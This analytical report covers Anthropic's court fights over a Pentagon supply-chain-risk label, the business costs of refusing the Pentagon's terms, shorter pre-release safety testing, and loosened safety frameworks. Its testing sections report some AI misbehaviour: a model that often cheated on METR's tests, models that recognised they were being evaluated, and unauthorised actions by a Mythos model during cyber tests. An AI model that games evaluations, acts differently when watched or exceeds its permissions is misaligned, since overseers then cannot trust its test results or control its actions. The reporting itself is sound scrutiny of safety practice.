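Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The case before Lin in California challenged the designation under section 3252, a 2010 law on national security systems, as well as Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with military contractors. The case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, challenged only the designation under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing.

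Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use, and the Pentagon tested each new model before deploying it. The government then argued that a future model might contain hidden changes, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" AI model.

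Lin concluded that the Pentagon had stopped trusting Anthropic because of its public statements. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing protected speech. She also held that it had denied Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand and had not met the requirements of the law it relied on. She doubted that officials feared sabotage at all, since Michael was still pursuing a deal on 4 March and the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in April.

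The government reasonably countered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that officials acted only after it rejected their contract terms. Lin answered that the two bans had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and consistently praised its work. This only partly answers the government's argument, because Anthropic's refusal of a direct demand was new. The breadth of the penalties is stronger evidence of retaliation. A failed contract negotiation does not explain why agencies with no role in national security had to stop using Claude, or why a military contractor should end unrelated business with Anthropic.

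The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In April, it had refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

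Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's presence in its systems as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas also accepted the operational argument, referring to the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in a Reuters report in Defense News. The majority rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

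The different laws explain part of the split. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the Pentagon told the appeals court the two designations were "distinct agency actions", so Lin's ruling did not decide the second case. Lin was also judging a much wider set of penalties. But both courts considered whether the government had retaliated, and the government relied heavily on Michael's memo in both cases. The courts disagreed on that question, mainly about how far judges should defer to the Pentagon.

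The judges also drew different conclusions from the unpredictability of AI. Lin saw it as no reason to single out Anthropic, because every model is unpredictable. At a hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that unpredictability, together with the Pentagon's distrust of the supplier, could be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On that view, the Pentagon could apply the label to almost any AI company it distrusted. Anthropic made a similar objection on 13 October, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.

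Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic. Lin wrote that it was free to choose its AI supplier, and her March injunction had not required it to use Claude. The Pentagon had some reason to go further, since contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, and ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from those products. It used a rarely invoked security law, though it could still have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed.

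The designation under the 2018 law remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

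## What does it cost a company to keep a restriction its rivals have dropped?

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best-documented case of an AI company keeping its restrictions, mainly because its executives had to describe the damage in court. Anthropic lost the business those terms covered. The government also punished it with measures that affected far more than that business, and some private customers delayed or reduced their contracts out of caution, though nobody had ordered them to.

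A company that turns down a contract loses the revenue from it. The other two costs depend on how the buyer and everyone else react, so they are hard to estimate in advance. In Anthropic's case, they were also potentially much larger than the lost revenue.

### What Anthropic told the court

When Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, it asked for an early order suspending the government's measures. To get one, it had to show that it would probably suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, so it had good reason to emphasise the damage. Its executives could be prosecuted for lying in their declarations, but many of their figures were forecasts of what would happen if the measures stayed in force.

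The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published a Reuters list of the main claims. The table sorts those claims by type of cost. "Recurring revenue" here means the yearly value of continuing contracts.

| Cost | What the executives declared | Forecast or event |
|---|---|---|
| Refused business | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk from Defense Department work alone | Forecast |
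| Refused business | Immediate loss of more than $150 million in recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts | Forecast |
| Punishment | Loss of 50% to 100% of revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the department | Forecast |
| Punishment | More than $500 million in expected public-sector recurring revenue could shrink substantially or disappear | Forecast |
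| Punishment | A partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project, ending an expected pipeline of more than $100 million | The switch happened; the pipeline was an expectation |
| Caution | More than 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic with doubts | Event |
| Caution | Disrupted talks with financial institutions, worth about $180 million in total | Event, but the deals were unsigned |
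| Caution | One customer paused a $15 million contract; another cut a contract from $10 million to $5 million | Event |
| All of these | 2026 revenue lower by "multiple billions of dollars" | Forecast |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. The largest figure came from Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, who adjusted it for how likely each customer was to take a "maximal reading" of the government's actions. A contractor that took Hegseth's post literally would have dropped Claude altogether, while one that followed the narrower formal designation would have removed it only from Pentagon work. Rao's estimate therefore depended on a guess about how cautious other companies' lawyers would be.

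That helps to explain why Anthropic's estimates covered such a wide range. Its complaint said "hundreds of millions of dollars" were at risk in the near term, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*. At a hearing the next day, Anthropic's lawyer said the harm to 2026 revenue could range from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions, according to Rachel Metz's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic tells judge it could lose billions if US shuns AI tool* (2026).

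A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that the designation would have little impact on its business, Semafor reported. Amodei said the law behind it was too narrow to affect work unrelated to Pentagon contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the reassurance concerned the formal designation, while the forecasts also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's post. But Anthropic also chose its emphasis to keep customers calm and to get a judge to act quickly. "Multiple billions" is best read as an estimate of a bad outcome rather than the most likely one.

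### The business Anthropic refused

The Pentagon's business was a small part of Anthropic's revenue. In a funding announcement before the designation, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) at $14 billion. The $150 million it expected to lose immediately was about 1% of that. Its July 2025 contract had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year.

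Current revenue understates what Anthropic gave up, though. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business, said the run rate from public-sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic projected that the business would reach multiple billions of dollars within five years. One month of rapid growth is a weak basis for a five-year projection, but the market Anthropic gave up was clearly growing.

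Rivals took over most of Anthropic's classified work for the Pentagon. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, told reporters that "about 90%" of the department's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models. The work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months before, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael's figure is a rough estimate of workloads and doesn't measure the value of the lost business. He also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had an obvious interest in saying the switch had gone well.

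The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report summarised in Korean by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. It had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August, but the work took longer because Claude was built into so many systems. That dependence gave Anthropic some bargaining power in February, but most of that power disappeared once the replacements worked.

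Anthropic would have lost part of this work even if it had signed. Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", and that his priority was to have several. Anthropic would probably have ended up sharing the classified networks with OpenAI, xAI and Google. By refusing, it lost the share it would have kept, presumably well below 90%.

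### Punishment beyond the contract

Because of Trump's order, Anthropic lost customers that had no part in the argument over weapons and surveillance. Six months earlier, it had agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to supply Claude to all three branches of government. Judge Lin's August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how quickly agencies responded to the order. The purchasing agency suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's post, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed it, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access, and the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile had issued stop-work orders.

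Contractors that had built Claude into their products had a harder problem. Their trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. They also said companies had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help.

Some of the largest companies were less worried. Fortune (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single AI supplier. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. This was good news for Anthropic because it showed that a major partner did not take Hegseth's post literally. Lockheed's comment was less comforting, because a customer that can easily replace Anthropic has little reason to defend it.

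The full punishment lasted less than a month. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, so nobody found out whether Rao's forecast was right. In August she repeated his figures as losses Anthropic "fears" if the restrictions stood, but did not find that it had lost those sums. The designation under the 2018 law, which was not before her, remained in force.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued at the time, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, that Anthropic "would be fine without government business" and that the danger came from the measures Hegseth added to Trump's order. Anthropic's own figures support him. The immediate loss of Pentagon revenue was about 1% of the company's run rate. Losing "multiple billions" would have meant losing at least $2 billion, or about a seventh of the run rate.

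The government also punished Anthropic unevenly. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model by around April. In June, DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to the model's successor. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that in early September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while Michael stressed that the company was still a designated risk. Other agencies wanted Anthropic's model badly enough to work around the dispute, which a company with a more ordinary product could not have counted on.

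### Customers who became cautious

More than 100 customers expressed "deep fear, confusion and doubt", but a worried customer may well stay. Paused negotiations can also resume. Talks over the $50 million contract that Anthropic's lawyer mentioned at the March hearing were paused, and that amount may already be included in the $180 million in disrupted talks.

The financial technology company that halved its contract is better evidence, because it actually reduced its spending and gave the "situation" with the Pentagon as the reason. It was not a defence contractor removing Claude from military work, so the designation gave it no legal reason to spend less. The lost $5 million is trivial for Anthropic, but the example shows that a dispute with one buyer can frighten customers in an unrelated industry.

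Nobody can count the companies that chose another supplier without contacting Anthropic. The executives wrote their declarations before Lin ruled, so the declarations also leave out customers who were worried in March and felt reassured after the injunction.

### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic also won some goodwill. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after the refusal, which suggests that many people approved of it, or at least that the publicity made them curious. The financial value of those downloads is unclear, since the app is free to download and Anthropic makes much of its money from businesses.

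Anthropic's revenue then rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Investors did not seem deterred either. The funding round before the designation valued the company at $380 billion. By June, *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analysis for the data company PitchBook, was examining what would justify a valuation of $965 billion.

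Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned if it had signed, so we can't conclude that the refusal cost it very little, or even paid for itself. Suppose the refusal cost it $500 million in the third quarter. Without that loss, its revenue would have been $17.5 billion, and it would have grown 12.5-fold over the year instead of about 12-fold. An outsider looking at the growth rate would never notice that half a billion dollars was missing.

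Anthropic's growth also has an explanation unrelated to the Pentagon. Before the designation, the company said its run-rate revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years, so a 12-fold increase roughly continued the trend. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, largely to an early focus on enterprise customers.

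Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, but by then Lin's injunction had suspended the most damaging measures. The results show that Anthropic could thrive after refusing the Pentagon while a court protected it from most of the punishment. They are also evidence against one of Rao's warnings, that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence, though he was describing measures that the court soon stopped.

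### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, potentially the largest ever, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A prospectus has to disclose serious risks, and shareholders may sue a company that leaves one out, so companies tend to list anything that might go wrong. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that warnings about changes in government policy are routine, especially for government contractors.

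Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the Pentagon's designation. Reuters saw the passage in an earlier version, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It is unclear from the wording whether any such losses had already occurred. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections. Its executives had described much the same reactions in March.

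The prospectus also covers disputes that should not be counted as costs of keeping a restriction. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to make sure it complied (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The department later lifted the restrictions. Losing its best models for a time may have cost Anthropic a good deal, but the order concerned exports, not the company's limits on military use.

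*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other risks from the prospectus, including a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and possible antitrust scrutiny of Anthropic's deals with large technology companies. Anthropic also told investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts. The refusal may have increased that risk, but so did Anthropic's lobbying and its executives' public statements, and there is no good way to separate their effects. Anthropic said it expected to continue its political advocacy.

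### Earlier refusals

Google passed up defense work in 2018, partly because of its new AI principles. It chose not to renew its Project Maven contract, and that October it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the JEDI work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. It might not have won the contract, so the $10 billion should not be counted as a loss. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and gave Google a share of the replacement the following year.

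Google lost a chance at some business, but the Pentagon did not label it a security risk or tell other companies to avoid it. Google was turning down particular projects, and the Pentagon had other suppliers at the time. Anthropic's technology was already in use on classified systems when the company refused a term that Hegseth wanted in every AI contract. Those differences may explain part of the harsher response to Anthropic, although the two refusals also came under different defence secretaries.

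In his February statement on the Pentagon dispute, Amodei said Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is the company's own, from a statement meant to show its loyalty to the United States. If it is roughly right, Anthropic had already absorbed a loss similar in size to the Pentagon business it put at risk in 2026. But the earlier decision suited the US government, so the company had no reason to fear retaliation from Washington.

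### Who can afford to hold out

Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers and its revenue was growing quickly. Its ownership structure should also help it resist pressure from investors after the share sale. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the trust that looks after its public mission can elect a majority of the board. Outside shareholders who want Anthropic to take the Pentagon's money will not be able to vote the board out, but they can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise the money it needs.

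A smaller company would be in a much weaker position. If a start-up earned $40 million a year, $30 million of it from defence contractors, losing between half and all of its defence revenue, the range that Rao forecast for Anthropic, would cut its total revenue by 38% to 75%. It might run out of money before a court ruled on its case. Anthropic got its first injunction in 17 days, but its challenge to the other designation was still going in November, eight months after it sued.

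The prospect of similar treatment may also discourage companies that have never argued with the Pentagon. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared the government could do the same to them without any findings or process. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in October a bipartisan group of former officials warned that the appeals court's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Both groups supported Anthropic's side, but contractors still have good reason to take what happened to the company seriously.

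A company may drop a restriction even when it can afford to keep it. Google's huge advertising business meant it could have borne the loss of Pentagon contracts more easily than Anthropic could, but it removed its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon punished anyone for keeping one.

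## Has the time spent testing models before release shrunk across the industry?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers had with a new model from months to days, according to eight people familiar with the process. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The sources also said that testing had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

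These people knew how long they had with a model and whether they had finished their work, but they were less able to judge OpenAI's testing as a whole. An outside tester would not normally know which earlier versions OpenAI's staff had examined or what its automated tests had found. Testers of the same model can also get different amounts of time. The Financial Times story described days of testing for OpenAI's o3 model, but METR had 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by METR's.

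OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and that it used automated tools and ran tests on "near final" models. A spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the company's practices were "really rigorous" and that talk of reduced testing was not "very fair". OpenAI did not say in either reply how many days it spent on testing.

An account of GPT-4's testing suggests that the length of testing matters. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with the tests said they had revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. A one-week test might have missed them, although testers of later models would have known to look for them.

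### The known testing windows

Companies disclose some testing windows in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, and outside evaluators disclose others. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the public figures up to April 2026, using Claude for the research and spot-checking the results. The table combines those figures with the Financial Times figure for GPT-4 and later reports from evaluators, OpenAI and the press. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute. A dash marks a detail missing from these sources, which the company may have published elsewhere.

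| Company | Model and release date | Outside tester | Time before release | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | Various | Six months | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Various | About two and a half months, inferred from dates | Snapshots from several stages of training |
| OpenAI | o1-mini and o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier version |
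| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | First access four weeks before; three weeks of testing | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (preview) | METR | — | Final version |
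| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Near-final version |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | AISI | "Limited" | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September 2026 | AISI | None, reportedly | None |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | — |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | First access 7 days before | Early snapshot |
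| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | — |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | — |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | METR | "Limited" window in March | Early version |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, by early September 2026 | AISI | None, reportedly | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | AISI | None, reportedly | None |
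| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Various | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 version |
| Google | Later Gemini models | — | — | — |
| Meta, xAI | All models | — | — | — |

The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most testing methods and serious risks. Among the known testing periods since GPT-4o, only GPT-5's was that long. METR first received the model 20 business days before its release.

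### Days, effort and depth

The number of days spent testing a model is a crude measure of how thorough the testing was. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also considers how closely evaluators can examine a model and how much the company tells them about it.

Testers can rarely work at full capacity on every day they have access to a model. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming (trying to provoke dangerous behaviour). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could run large numbers of tests on only two of its three days. The amount of testing also depends on the number of people. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5 with more than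 70 experts, though Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and so hardly independent.

Automated testing can fit a lot of work into a short period. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. That equals about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI called its safeguard testing more intensive than for any earlier release, which gives some support to its 2025 reply. But these searches test how hard the safeguards are to get past, so they don't establish how dangerous the model would be without them.

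Testers may also get a different model from the one released to the public. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before release. Outside red-teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, more than two months before launch. Yet Windows Central recounts a report that OpenAI's own safety team had little time to test GPT-4o, and that the company sent invitations to the launch party before the team had run its tests. Both accounts could be true, because testers may have early snapshots for months but the finished model for only days.

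METR had much deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final version, another version without the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. Even so, METR (2026) could not measure the model's abilities reliably because the model cheated so often on the tests. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working hours, that a model can complete in half its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

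The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing has also become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. When Apollo tested Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Even if a company gave testers the same number of days for every model, it would probably learn less from the tests each time.

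Companies also need time after testing to act on the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting biological and chemical tests, asks companies to state how long their safety teams had to consider results before release. It treats a few hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management. METR finished testing the o1 models three days before OpenAI released them, and it shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release.

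### Whether other companies followed OpenAI

OpenAI clearly gave testers less time after GPT-4, but most of the drop came well before the Financial Times reported it. METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024. After the report, METR got more time for a while. It received GPT-5 four weeks before release, then had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In 2026, SecureBio had eight days and Apollo had three, but these figures do not necessarily show a further fall because the two groups test for different dangers than METR does.

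Anthropic's first known testing window dates from February 2025, when METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. METR also had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a week that month, so the two companies were giving the same evaluator about the same amount of time two months before the Financial Times story. No earlier figure is available to show whether Anthropic had also cut its testing time from months or had always allowed about a week.

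The best evidence of a decline at Anthropic comes from AISI, which had about a week to test Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. But this covers only three models in just over four months. The drop to three days also came 17 months after METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic was matching OpenAI.

Only for OpenAI is there good evidence that testing windows shrank from months to days. For Google there is one vague figure for testing time, from February 2024, and for Meta and xAI there are none. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators generally get days rather than weeks, which supports the claim that short windows are common but doesn't show that they have shrunk.

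In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, Kelly reports. The reason is unclear. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that AISI had recently reported unauthorised actions by the previous Mythos model during cyber tests, but there is no evidence that Anthropic was reacting to this. Anthropic did report that METR, another outside tester, had examined the model.

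Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep three new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior US official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, which fits the policy only if US officials had already finished testing it. If Politico's account is right, the two companies acted alike because the White House had made the same request of both. The request also doesn't show that the models got less testing overall, because it was meant to let American testers go first.

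### Innocent explanations for shorter windows

Companies now release models more often, and many of the changes are smaller. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 roughly two months apart. It could not have tested each for six months without slowing its releases or testing several models at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest that giving outside testers fairly basic access might be enough for a minor update. They also note that longer testing takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule.

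This explanation doesn't work for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI described it as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed and the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Such a model would seem to need longer testing, but Apollo had three days.

Evaluators also get faster with practice. GPT-4's testers had to work out what to look for, whereas METR can run an existing set of tasks on each new model. The private firms that search for jailbreaks in OpenAI's models have worked on several launches and know its safeguards. But old tests become less useful as models improve, and new ones take time to develop. OpenAI retired two of its older cybersecurity tests with Astra because models had become too good at them for the results to distinguish between models. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the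 experiments it needed would have taken significant time.

Companies can also begin testing during training and finish much of the work before the final version exists. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely inside the company. Early testing makes the last few days before launch less important for OpenAI's own staff, but it helps outside evaluators only if the company gives them early versions too. AISI could not complete its tests of how well overseers could monitor Astra while the model carried out tasks on its own, and it said that the limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

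A staged release can add testing time that these figures don't include. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that, at the US government's request, the company first offered the models to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI published the full system card 13 days later. If problems came up in between, OpenAI could still fix them before most people had access.

### Late and missing safety reports

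A company can test a model and still publish the results late, or not at all. In early 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing its safety report. On 14 April it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". That reason could not have excused the Deep Research delay because, as Obsolete pointed out, OpenAI's own report called Deep Research a frontier model.

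Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and had still not published a safety report by mid-April. Fortune reported that this broke voluntary commitments Google had made to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul. Google treated the March release as experimental and published a model card later in April. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August.

Three competitors released models without timely safety reports within about six months, which looks more like companies loosening restrictions one after another than the time they spent testing does. The evidence that they were matching each other is still weak. OpenAI was late with its report for Deep Research before Google was late with Gemini's, and then released GPT-4.1 while Google's report was still missing, so it is hard to tell which company led. Neither company mentioned a rival in its explanation.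 A missing report also doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, but without one, outsiders can't check how long the testing lasted or what the results were.

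## How were promises to hold back dangerous models rewritten?

Testing a model for dangers helps only if the company acts on what it finds. In their first safety frameworks, published three months apart in late 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to hold back any model that was too dangerous for their existing safeguards. Both companies have since changed their rules to give themselves more freedom to proceed with such models and to take their rivals' behaviour into account.

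### OpenAI's texts of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI (2023) scored its models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It scored each model before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could keep developing it only if it scored "high" or below.

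OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 has no such ceiling. OpenAI may release a model with "High" capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the safeguards, and company leaders decide whether to release the model. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 draft also let OpenAI release a dangerous model if safeguards brought its score down to "medium" or lower. But that draft defined "medium" for each area. For biological weapons, it meant that a model helped existing experts make a known threat. The 2025 version gives no comparable definition of "sufficiently".

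OpenAI retained a promise to halt further development if a model reached "Critical" capability, the top level of its scale, until it had specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025, it had no such model and expected to revise the framework before it had one. GPT-6 Astra reached that level for cybersecurity in September 2026, so OpenAI had to specify those safeguards before continuing development, unless it had changed the rule by then.

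OpenAI tightened some thresholds and loosened others. In 2023, a model was "critical" for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Under the 2025 text, doing so in many well-defended critical systems is enough, so OpenAI has to act sooner. For biological weapons, OpenAI had rated a model "high" if it helped an expert develop any new kind of threat, reasoning that weak new threats give warning of catastrophic ones. Under the 2025 text, help for experts counts only if the new threat is highly dangerous.

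OpenAI also loosened its promise of outside checks. In 2023 it said independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In 2025 it promised to bring in outside testers if it decided a release warranted deeper testing, and if such testing was available and feasible.

The 2025 framework no longer tracks persuasion. Under the 2023 draft, OpenAI would have had to hold back a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" until safeguards lowered its score. OpenAI explained that the framework now covered only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not fit. It would rely instead on rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. These measures may well catch abuses, but they work mostly after release,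 and none would require OpenAI to withhold a model for being too persuasive. In the 2023 draft, OpenAI had warned that such a model "could dramatically affect elections", a serious harm that is hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

The 2025 framework also contains a competitor clause, under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies when another leading developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it:

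- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

These are real constraints, and the duty to announce the change is probably the most useful because outsiders can check it. The condition on overall risk is weaker because OpenAI alone judges whether it is met, and a careless rival makes it easier to meet. Suppose a rival's unguarded model adds 100 units of risk. OpenAI's release, with reduced safeguards, might add only 10, since most people who want dangerous help can already get it from the rival. An increase of 10% may not seem meaningful, but five companies reasoning this way in turn would add 50 units.

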